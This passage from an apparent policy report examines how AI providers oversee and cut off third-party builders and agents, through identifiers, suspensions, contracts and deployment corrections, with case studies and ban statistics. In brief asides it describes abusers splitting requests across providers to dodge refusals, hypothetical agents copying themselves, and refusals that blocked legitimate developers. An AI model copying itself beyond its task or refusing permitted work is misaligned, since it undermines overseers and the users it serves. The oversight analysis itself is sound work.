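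The same platform sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, so each company saw only part of the research. The dating studio also divided its work, using Claude for conversation and other companies' models for photographs and suggested replies. Providers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did in both cases, but a provider has to notice abuse before it can share anything. Abusers may also choose an older model from the same provider. A researcher working on bird flu spent several weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were less capable than Anthropic's best models and had weaker safeguards. Anthropic thinks they gave little help.

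Some research can produce either a medicine or a poison, and the text may not show which the researcher wants, so better classifiers will not resolve every case. Anthropic concludes that it needs information about the customer and their institution, some retained data, and special access programmes for the most capable biology models. This seems right for biology, though it favours established institutions over independent researchers who may be just as careful.

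Even with complete records, a provider could do little about an agent that breaks no rule. The factory purchasing agent described earlier would send Claude tool definitions for paying suppliers and starting extra copies of itself. A provider could train a classifier to detect that combination, much as Anthropic used Claude to sort tool calls in its study of agent autonomy. But the detectors that providers describe mostly target known harms, copying and attempts to get around restrictions. To use one for pacing, a provider would first need a rule about which untested powers an agent may have.

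### Identifiers for users and agents

Builders can create the end-user codes described earlier without giving OpenAI anyone's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a fixed string that does not directly reveal the original. The codes are optional, but without them OpenAI may respond to suspicious cybersecurity traffic by suspending the whole organisation, instead of temporarily suspending only the user concerned.

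Model gateways, which pass requests to several providers' models, can preserve the information that distinguishes a builder's users. OpenRouter's *User tracking* explains that the gateway combines a builder's code for each user into a hashed identity when a provider requires one. If the builder sends no code, all its users share one identity, so a block caused by one user can affect them all.

These codes identify people, but one person may run twenty agents, and a whole company may share one agent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider identifiers for the agents themselves, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agent that could link its actions to a person or company, shape how it deals with others, and help detect and remedy harm.

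An identifier would be most useful for pacing if it came with facts about the agent, such as who built it, which tools it has and whether anyone has tested it with those tools. A provider could then give untested agents low rate limits. A bank or shop could also refuse to deal with untested agents, whichever model they used. This would add a check where the agent acts, which the model's provider usually cannot see. Banks and shops would also have to turn away agents without identifiers, or a dishonest builder could leave the identifier out. Criminals who steal API keys would presumably try to steal identifiers as well. A builder could also add a new tool after the test, so the record would need to identify the exact version tested.

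The main objection is privacy. An agent that reads someone's email, books their medical appointments and pays their lawyer leaves revealing records, and a permanent identifier would let companies or governments link them. Anthropic's September report gives some idea of how much a provider can learn from retained traffic. The company's investigators saw surveillance data, working passwords and businesses' internal plans, some of them sent by people who did not know their requests were going to Claude.

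One reply is that an identifier need not contain a name. The builder or another intermediary could keep the link between the identifier and the person, and disclose it only after serious harm or a court order. Hashing an email address alone protects it less than it may seem to, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them the same way and look for matches. Builders can prevent this by adding a secret value before hashing. They could also use a different identifier for each service. This would make it harder to follow an agent from a bank to a clinic, but it would equally hinder an investigator tracking a criminal.

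Another reply is that most agents do not need identifiers. A programme could require them only for agents that move large sums or control dangerous equipment, and let others, such as note-taking assistants, stay anonymous. Somebody would still have to issue the identifiers and decide when to withdraw them. If most services required an identifier, the issuer could shut an agent out of all those services at once, a power that no single model provider has today.

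## Suspending accounts and ending contracts

Revoking access is the bluntest of the five methods. Every request carries a credential that the provider's servers check, so the provider can stop an agent at its next request by invalidating that credential. It is harder to decide whom to cut off, how much warning to give, and what to do about people who rely on the agent.

### From suspicion to a disabled key

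A case usually begins with a classifier's flag, a tip, or a connection to an account the provider has already banned. The provider then chooses how much to shut off. If a key has leaked onto the public web, OpenAI may disable only that key, because the person misusing it is most likely a thief. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation, or block a single end user if the builder gives each user a separate code.

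How much warning a provider gives depends on whom it suspects. An organisation that may be honest can get a warning first, such as OpenAI's seven-day notice for risky GPT-5 requests. Providers don't warn a network of fake accounts, because that would give its operators time to move elsewhere.

Unlike an agent that has reached a rate limit, a revoked agent can't regain access by waiting. Suppose the factory purchasing agent loses its model at step 30 of 50, just after ordering a pallet of bearings and before recording the order. The order still stands, and the factory may order the bearings again. But the harness has kept the history, so a person or another model can work out what remains to be done. A builder that ran the agent on the provider's servers could lose the history along with the model.

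The customer can then appeal, in Anthropic's case by filling in an online form. The account normally stays closed during the appeal. The customer may not know which requests caused the suspension, and the provider has a reason not to explain, because the details would help abusers avoid its detectors. A builder with ten thousand users may have to search its own logs for the offender. Builders that keep good records therefore have a better chance of regaining access, though keeping them is harder for a product that promises its users privacy.

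### Standard terms and negotiated contracts

Most builders accept whatever terms the provider publishes. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 allowed the company to end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It could also suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believed the customer was breaking its usage rules. It only had to make reasonable efforts to send written notice of a suspension, so the customer might get no warning.

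Large customers can negotiate their own terms. OpenAI said in its notice to Cursor, discussed below, that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to make them comply with its terms and to provide for "safety at scale". Such a contract can set a notice period, guarantee capacity, or specify what happens if a competitor buys the customer. It can also restrict the provider, whose right to end the contract may last only for a limited time.

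A long notice period gives a customer such as a hospital time to replace its software, but it would also let a dangerous agent keep running. The contract should therefore give the provider a separate right to cut off access quickly in an emergency.

### Deployment corrections

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that developers should plan for emergencies before they release a model. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer imposes after release, in response to a dangerous ability, behaviour or use that tests missed or that appeared later. The tools and software that outsiders build around a model are one source of these unexpected dangers.

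A provider can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, forbid a type of use or, most severely, shut the model down. If purchasing agents started to place runaway orders, for example, the provider could lower the request limits of the accounts involved or stop accepting tool definitions for making payments. Either measure would disrupt far fewer people than shutting the model down.

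O'Brien and colleagues borrow their procedure from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for intrusions they cannot rule out. A developer prepares by deciding who may order a restriction and by rehearsing it. It then monitors the model in use and analyses what it finds. If it has to restrict the model, it afterwards fixes the problem and restores service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up a team for this work, and write the restrictions into their agreements with customers. Agreeing to emergency limits in advance lets a builder design its product to keep working under them.

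A simple calculation shows when speed is worth the disruption. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *h* the harm it would do each day, *n* the number of days of notice under consideration, and *c* the extra harm that users would suffer from having no notice. Cutting off the agent immediately does less expected harm than giving notice if

*pnh* > *c*.

If there is a 10% chance of a danger that would cost $5 million a day, giving two weeks' notice has an expected cost of $7 million, so an immediate cutoff is justified if it costs users less than that. If the provider's reason is purely commercial, waiting creates no expected harm, and safety doesn't justify a short notice.

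The harm to users, *c*, can be large. A clinic's scheduling agent may stop overnight after moving half the next day's appointments. A programmer who relies on one tool has to learn another in the middle of a project. Users of a builder's product usually have no contract with the model's provider and may not know which model they depend on. Providers can reduce the harm by offering a weaker model as a fallback, letting running jobs finish, or blocking new customers before existing ones. Builders can reduce it by keeping a second model ready.

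A practised emergency procedure makes it easier to cut off a customer for a bad reason. But the provider already has the technical power to do that, and a written procedure at least gives customers a standard to hold the provider to. A more serious problem is that a provider loses revenue when it restricts a popular agent, and builders may move to a competitor that does not. Each provider therefore has a reason to wait for stronger evidence than it would need if all providers acted together.

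The best-documented cutoffs of large customers were not emergency corrections. They arose mostly from ownership and competition.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf is a coding tool that let its users choose among several companies' models. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy it. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, Windsurf's users could use the new models only with their own API keys. Early in June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to older Claude models.

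In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. It could buy some capacity from other companies that served the models, but not enough to meet demand, so it reserved what it had for paying customers and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. According to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*, people on free accounts or trials of the paid plan lost direct access to the Claude models but could still connect their own API keys.

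Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. But van Klinken pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent (*Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, 2025).

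OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed on 11 July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that Windsurf's prospective owner mattered more to Anthropic than computing capacity did, though Anthropic may have found more capacity in the preceding six weeks.

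The cutoff did Windsurf some damage in the meantime. The American Bazaar relayed that Ronald Mannak, a startup founder and Windsurf customer, had switched to Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there. Anthropic kept his business through Cursor. Nobody claimed that Windsurf's agent was dangerous, so it is hard to see why its users needed to lose the service within a week.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

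Two months later Anthropic applied Kaplan's reasoning to OpenAI itself. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude earlier that week. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and tested it against its own models on coding, writing and safety. Neither company said publicly how much notice OpenAI had received.

Anthropic said it cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI had breached its terms, which forbade customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. A spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic. The companies may have been describing different activities, since comparing two models'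 answers is different from using one model to write the other's code.

Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the ban did not noticeably delay it. Later that month the two companies published results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

The ban on competing products gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, for example, even though Cursor competes with Claude Code. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* quotes Quinn Slack, head of the coding startup Amp and a longtime Anthropic customer, as saying that a single winner in the model race could "push around and stomp their customers". A builder in this position cannot tell from the terms alone whether the provider sees it as a valued customer or a rival.

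### China

OpenAI has never offered its API in mainland China, but for years developers there reached it through proxies or intermediaries. In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed some of them, giving about two weeks' notice that from 9 July it would take extra measures to block traffic from unsupported regions. In the emails, the company treated this as enforcement of an existing rule. It gave no detailed public reason for acting then, though some observers linked the move to pressure from the US government.

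Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, responded quickly to OpenAI's cutoff of direct access in China by offering free tokens and help with moving to their own models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China through its Azure cloud.

Anthropic already refused customers located in China, but companies with Chinese owners could buy Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic went further and excluded any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it does not serve. A Singapore startup majority-owned by a Beijing company could no longer use Claude, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

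The Financial Times reported that the rule took effect immediately and that an Anthropic executive expected it to cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel the companies it covers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to support military work or train competing models. Critics saw a commercial motive in the concern about competing models. The expected loss of revenue suggests that Anthropic was not simply protecting its sales, although keeping Claude's answers from rivals may be worth more to it than the revenue it gave up.

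Zhipu again offered free tokens and a quick way to switch. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, removed Claude from the international version of its coding tool Trae in early November, two months after the announcement. Anthropic's later reports of fraudulent accounts and resellers show that many others kept using Claude in secret. An ownership rule works best on companies with a public name and a product to protect, which are the least likely to hide their use.

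The rule also doesn't depend on what an agent does. It applies to both a Chinese-owned company's spelling checker and its autonomous trading agent, and would apply to neither if the company were Canadian-owned.

### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor became popular partly because its users could switch between models from competing companies. SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models in February 2026, and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor.

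OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. The limit was probably 90 days, since 12 November was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. If so, OpenAI had to decide within that time or risk losing the right to cancel.

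Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models until the deadline but receive no new ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so developers who wanted to use the newest model in Cursor effectively had six days' notice instead of 76.

OpenAI said it acted because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, relaying The Decoder, describes a licence for Twitter's data, worth about $2 million a year, that Musk ended because he thought the price was too low. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that he admitted xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI added that it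 had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra.

Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", while Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Truell also wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). That figure predates Astra, and Truell did not say whether he was counting people, requests or tokens. He also had an interest in reassuring customers.

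Outsiders suspected other motives. IDC argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative. OpenAI was also in a legal fight with Musk, who had lost a $150 billion lawsuit against it in May. OpenAI's own explanation could still be true alongside these, since a company that has caught a competitor copying its models has both a commercial and a contractual reason to stop supplying it.

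Developers would still have had several ways to use OpenAI's models. On a help page, OpenAI (2026) told Cursor's users that they could enter their own API keys, install the Codex extension inside Cursor, or connect through Amazon Bedrock, Azure or a compatible gateway. Cursor accepted the keys and gateways only for chat and agents on the user's own computer, not for autocomplete, cloud agents or automations. The cutoff would therefore have removed OpenAI's models from some of Cursor's least supervised agents, but only because of how Cursor had designed its product.

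Cursor could already substitute Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July and offered on every plan, or its own model, Composer 2.5. Anthropic had responded differently to Windsurf, but it promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor even though a competitor now owned the company. Cursor also kept talking to OpenAI.

On the day of the deadline, OpenAI extended access. In its 12 November update, it described the extension as temporary but gave no new end date, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November. A day later, Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, noted that Truell was still promising a choice of models and that keeping this promise depended partly on a rival.

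OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on a new contract on 2 December, under which Grok Build offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, as well as improvements to OpenAI's safeguards. Neither company disclosed the price. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams but did not say what it was.

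### Revocation as a bargaining threat

OpenAI's threat probably helped it get tighter terms. Its main complaint was that Musk's companies had misused its models' outputs, and the new contract restricts the use of outputs. SpaceX had little reason to accept such restrictions while the old contract was running, but the notice let OpenAI reopen the negotiation.

But OpenAI also conceded a lot. In August it would not trust SpaceX with any future model, but in December it supplied the most powerful one it sold. It had also let its own deadline pass, which may make its next threat less convincing. The threat was weak in some respects from the start, because SpaceX owned a substitute, Anthropic was offering more of another, and OpenAI stood to lose a large sales channel. Cursor brought in $608 million in revenue in the 48 days after the purchase, though OpenAI's share is unknown.

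Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two guesses by the technology site TechCrunch about why the companies settled. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Nobody has confirmed either guess. If they are right, the protections could be a minor part of a commercial bargain. The reversal is evidence against the theory that OpenAI mainly wanted to eliminate a Codex competitor, because OpenAI has now given that competitor its best model.

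A provider could use the same kind of threat for pacing, by telling a large builder that it would withhold the next model until the builder had tested its agent with all its tools and permissions. This would be more useful than an immediate ban because the builder would have both a reason and the time to do the testing. It would suit large builders best, since the provider has staff who talk to them and a contract it can amend. The provider could hardly negotiate separately with every small company that rents its models.

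There is no sign that OpenAI asked for anything like this. Two days before the agreement, SpaceX launched a version of Grok Build that lets agents in one session message each other and share discoveries. A job can also continue in the cloud after the user closes the terminal. The companies' announced protections concern misuse of the models and their outputs, and neither company has said that anyone must test the new functions with Astra.

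### What the law gives a customer who is cut off

The contract is usually a builder's main protection, but standard contracts offer little. A builder could sue if the provider ended the service without the promised notice. But both OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have excluded lost profits and capped damages at roughly what the builder paid over the previous year. A builder that spent $500 a month could recover at most about $6,000, even if the cutoff destroyed its business. The builder's own users would have to claim against the builder.

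Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has let customers of cloud services switch provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. From January 2027, the old provider may not charge for the switch. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) identifies two limits. Nobody has ruled on whether a model API counts as a covered service, and the switching rules are designed for customers who want to leave, so they don't help a customer whose provider has decided to end the service.

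The Act also restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another. It presumes that a right to end a contract at unreasonably short notice is unfair unless there are serious grounds for doing so. These rules cover terms about access to data and its use, so before a developer could rely on them, a court would have to decide whether they apply to renting a model. They would probably not cover a contract that both sides had really negotiated, as Cursor and OpenAI appear to have done.

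Some other laws do limit how a supplier can end a business relationship. An EU regulation of 2019 required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users reasons and normally 30 days' notice before ending their service, but a model API is not a marketplace. Under French commercial law, a company that abruptly ends an established business relationship, even in part, can owe damages if its written notice was too short for the length of the relationship. A French builder that had relied on one provider for years might use this rule, if it could persuade a court that French law applied to a contract written under foreign law.

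In the United States, no general statute gives a business that rents software a minimum notice period. Competition law may restrict a dominant provider, or several providers acting together, but it does not give every customer a right to service. None of these rules would probably stop a provider from suspending an agent it had good reason to think dangerous. The French rule has an exception for a customer that has broken the contract, and the Data Act's presumption has one for serious grounds. A provider would have a weaker case for suspending a builder that had broken no rule and had only given its agent an untested power, unless the contract already allowed suspension for that reason.

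## How often the levers have been used, and why

Windsurf and Cursor made the news when a provider moved to cut them off, but most account closures go unnoticed by outsiders. Anthropic alone closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The public record therefore consists of large anonymous totals and a few well-known disputes, and neither reliably shows how providers treat an ordinary builder.

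### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly totals on its Transparency Hub. The table shows the latest figures alongside those from the January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 editions. The last two columns are calculated from the others and are approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
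|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose nearly eightfold in early 2026, but growth probably accounts for part of the increase. Bans were more than 16 times as high as a year earlier, while revenue was 14 times as high, at $16.29 billion against $1.16 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). However, revenue is a poor measure of the number of accounts, and networks that open accounts in bulk can also raise the total, since shutting down one operator with 20,000 accounts counts as 20,000 bans.

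The stated grounds for bans have also changed. Until mid-2025 the hub listed only violations of the usage policy. It now also lists breaches of the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the rules on supported regions, so the total may include people banned for signing up from an unsupported country. It is unclear whether Anthropic started counting more kinds of ban or only described the same count more fully.

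In early 2026 Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. More than one appeal in ten succeeded, compared with about one in thirty in the previous half-year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. The number of wrongful bans remains unknown because few people appeal. A fraudster with thousands of accounts has little reason to contest each ban, and an honest customer may go to another company. Later figures will also be hard to compare with these. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reported that from 8 July users who appealed against a suspicion of fraud might have to provide an identity document and an image of their face.

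### Why nobody can calculate a rate for builders

The hub doesn't separate builders on the API from people who use the Claude app, and it counts only bans, not warnings, slowed accounts or blocked requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires, doesn't supply the missing figures because it covers only certain features of the Claude app.

Calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of active API accounts. The closest figures count customers instead. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reported that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Anthropic banned nearly five times that many accounts in the second half of 2025, so most of the banned accounts probably didn't belong to established businesses. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale reports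 more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, but most small builders would bring in less than that.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reported that customers who bought Claude through those three companies supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The hub has no information on whether its total includes any of these customers. It's impossible to tell from these figures what share of builders lost access, or whether builders lose it more often than app users do.

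In its prospectus, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from business that broke its rules, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), relaying the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, puts this at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion for the first nine months. The violations include unauthorised resale and use in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic explained that identifying violators takes time, and that they keep paying in the meantime.

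The estimated share of revenue from forbidden use is high for a company that bans millions of accounts. But because the estimate measures revenue, not accounts, a few companies copying Claude on a large scale could account for much of it. It also provides no information about untested agents, since a builder who deploys one may break no term and so appear in neither the estimate nor the ban total.

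A count of accounts also doesn't show how dangerous each one was. A summary on the news site goargulaainews.web.app (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 Claude accounts banned for misuse in cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers used 560 of these accounts to write malware and 54 to move through systems they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the cases from the first six months as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the next six.

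### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's threat reports count operations instead of accounts. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The June edition described ten cases from about three months. A network can consist of a few people or thousands of accounts. By that count, the 24,000 accounts behind the distillation that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would be three networks.

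Adding different providers' figures together may also count some attackers twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different points in their work.

The reports also focus more on ChatGPT users than on builders. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. The operators wrote social media posts and asked for code to automate logins. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI still bars access from China.

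### The named episodes

Restrictions on well-known companies are easier to study. In January 2026, engineers at xAI, then Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer answered them in Cursor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* quotes an email from co-founder Tony Wu, who believed Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major competitors. "We will take a hit on productivity," he wrote, though he thought it would push xAI to build its own coding tools. Anthropic declined to comment, according to ITC.ua's *А як же Grok?*. It was probably enforcing its ban on using Claude to build competing products, which it had already applied to OpenAI. Cursor's other customers kept Claude, so a provider can evidently cut off one of a builder's customers while still serving the builder.

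Musk's companies soon regained access to Claude. By October, xAI had become part of SpaceX, and that month Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that SpaceX's workplace agent would run partly on Claude. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) lists Anthropic's models among those that Grok Build's terminal tool supports.

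The widest restriction came from a US government order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026. The order barred only foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. More than 100 security specialists objected that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks after the controls began.

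The table lists these episodes and the others discussed so far, but leaves out routine retirements of models and tools. Each stated reason begins with its type, which is based on the main reason the provider gave or, if it gave none, on the most likely one.

| Date | Lever | Provider and target | Stated reason | Disputed or suspected reason | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–Nov 2022 | Usage rules and review | OpenAI: products built on GPT-3 | Caution: safeguards still in development | — | About two years |
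| Sept 2021 | Revocation | OpenAI: Project December | Caution: open-ended bots without a filter or monitoring | Overruling adults' choices | Yes, but the site used other models |
| July 2024 | Revocation | OpenAI: developers in China | Law and geography: unsupported region | US government pressure | Yes, with access through Azure |
| June 2025 | Revocation | Anthropic: Windsurf | Rivalry: expected sale to OpenAI; also capacity | How much capacity mattered | About six weeks |
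| Aug 2025 | Revocation | Anthropic: OpenAI | Rivalry: use of Claude on competing products | OpenAI called its tests standard practice | Partly; safety testing continued |
| Aug 2025 | Weekly caps | Anthropic: heavy subscribers | Capacity and price: nonstop use, shared accounts | — | No reported end |
| Sept 2025 | Revocation | Anthropic: majority Chinese-owned companies | Law and geography: Chinese state influence | Protection from competitors | Yes, with much evasion |
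| Sept 2025 | Revocation | Anthropic: state-sponsored hackers | Misuse: espionage | — | Unclear |
| Jan 2026 | Detection | Anthropic: OpenCode and similar harnesses | Capacity and price: unusual traffic on flat-rate plans | Favouring Claude Code | Yes |
| Jan 2026 | Revocation | Anthropic: xAI | Rivalry: no public statement | — | Claude in Musk's products by autumn |
| Feb 2026 | Revocation | Google: subscribers using OpenClaw | Capacity and price: outside tool on a flat-rate plan | Favouring its own tools | Unclear |
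| Feb and Sept 2026 | Detection and revocation | Anthropic: Chinese AI companies | Misuse: fraudulent accounts and distillation | Protection from competitors | Partly; some traffic moved to new accounts |
| Apr 2026 | Price | Anthropic: subscribers using OpenClaw | Capacity and price: heavy use | Favouring its own tools | Yes |
| Apr 2026 | Withheld model | Anthropic: Mythos Preview | Caution: large-scale cyberattacks | — | Two months for most abilities; cyber limits remain |
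| May 2026 | Revocation | Anthropic: a platform used by virologists | Misuse: dangerous biology | Intent unproven | No; its operator returned within days |
| June 2026 | Withheld models | Anthropic, on US orders: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Law and geography: national security | Whether the models were uniquely dangerous | Under three weeks for Fable |
| Aug 2026 | Delay and verified access | OpenAI: Astra's hacking abilities | Caution: critical level in tests | — | 24 days for the public version; cyber limits remain |
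| Aug–Dec 2026 | Notice of revocation | OpenAI: Cursor | Rivalry or ownership: distrust of SpaceX | Feud with Musk; competition with Codex | No; new contract |
| Sept 2026 | Withheld feature | OpenAI: tool calling with Astra on its older API | Caution, apparently: newer API has misalignment checks | — | Yes |
| Oct 2026 | Revocation | Anthropic: accounts in Russia | Law and geography: unsupported country | — | No reported end |
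| Nov 2026 | Usage rules | Anthropic: hazardous machines run by Claude | Caution: physical injury | — | Yes |

Of the 21 episodes, six were motivated mainly by caution about a new capability. Capacity and price, rivalry or ownership, and law and geography account for four each, and misuse for three. Some episodes could be classified differently. Distillation, for example, breaks Anthropic's rules but also helps its competitors. The virologists are also a borderline case. Anthropic banned the scientists in its biology cases even though, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company could not "assert that they intended harm." It seems to have acted partly because the work was dangerous regardless of who was doing it.

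### How many episodes were meant to slow a new kind of agent

The six cautious episodes are the candidates for pacing. GPT-3 review and the 2026 limits on hacking abilities look like the clearest cases. They applied to honest customers as well as criminals, and they ended or narrowed once the provider had better safeguards.

But Anthropic and OpenAI held back Mythos and Astra because of abilities they had found by testing the models, whereas the concern with an outsider's agent is that it may have abilities the developer never tested. OpenAI's GPT-3 review is a closer example because it covered outsiders' products, though few of those products could do anything except produce text. Project December isn't a separate example, because OpenAI was applying the same restrictions to one site.

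The two other cautious episodes, Anthropic's rules for hazardous machines and OpenAI's restriction on tool calling with Astra, deal with agents more directly. Both apply even to well-intentioned builders. They partly contradict the idea that cyber limits are the best cases of pacing, but they are mild, because a builder can install a stop button or move to the newer API and launch the same week without showing anyone a test of the finished agent.

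OpenClaw is a different sort of counterexample. Anthropic made this new kind of agent more expensive to run, but the reason it gave was capacity. If OpenClaw had used a tenth as many tokens, subscribers could probably have kept running it under the old terms. The June export order affected agents even more abruptly, since it stopped everything that ran on Fable, including harmless email sorters, but its purpose was to keep foreigners from using the model.

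The response to Auto-GPT points the other way, since OpenAI added tool calling within three months and made such agents easier to build.

The count depends on how strictly one defines pacing. All six cautious episodes count if any precaution about a new ability is enough. Three count if the provider must also have delayed something until safeguards were ready: GPT-3 review, Mythos, and Astra's hacking abilities. None of the 21 episodes counts if the provider must have delayed an outsider's agent because nobody had tested its memory, spending power or ability to copy itself.

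### What leaves no public trace

These counts cover only the episodes that became public, so they can't show how often providers act for each reason. Fourteen of the 21 involve Anthropic and only one involves Google. Anthropic publishes long reports about its own enforcement, and journalists follow its disputes closely, so the difference may be weak evidence of which company is stricter. The published misuse cases are also unusual. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that they "aren't typical misuse".

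Rivalry is probably overrepresented among known cases, because large companies have press offices and their disputes get news coverage. Wired reported on Anthropic cutting off OpenAI, but when a two-person company loses its account, the only public record may be a complaint on a developer forum.

Refusals are even harder to count, because the model declines the work but the customer keeps the account. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported that new restrictions had also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. Anthropic's ban totals would not include these refusals. A builder whose agent fails occasionally may also blame their own code and never learn that a safeguard caused the failure.

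Rules can restrict builders without leading to a ban, because some builders give up before a provider has to act. After Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies in 2025, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI in China, told the news agency AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest, partly because those companies were already choosing Chinese models. Other builders may have dropped a product after reading a rule, or never joined the GPT-3 waitlist because they expected a refusal.

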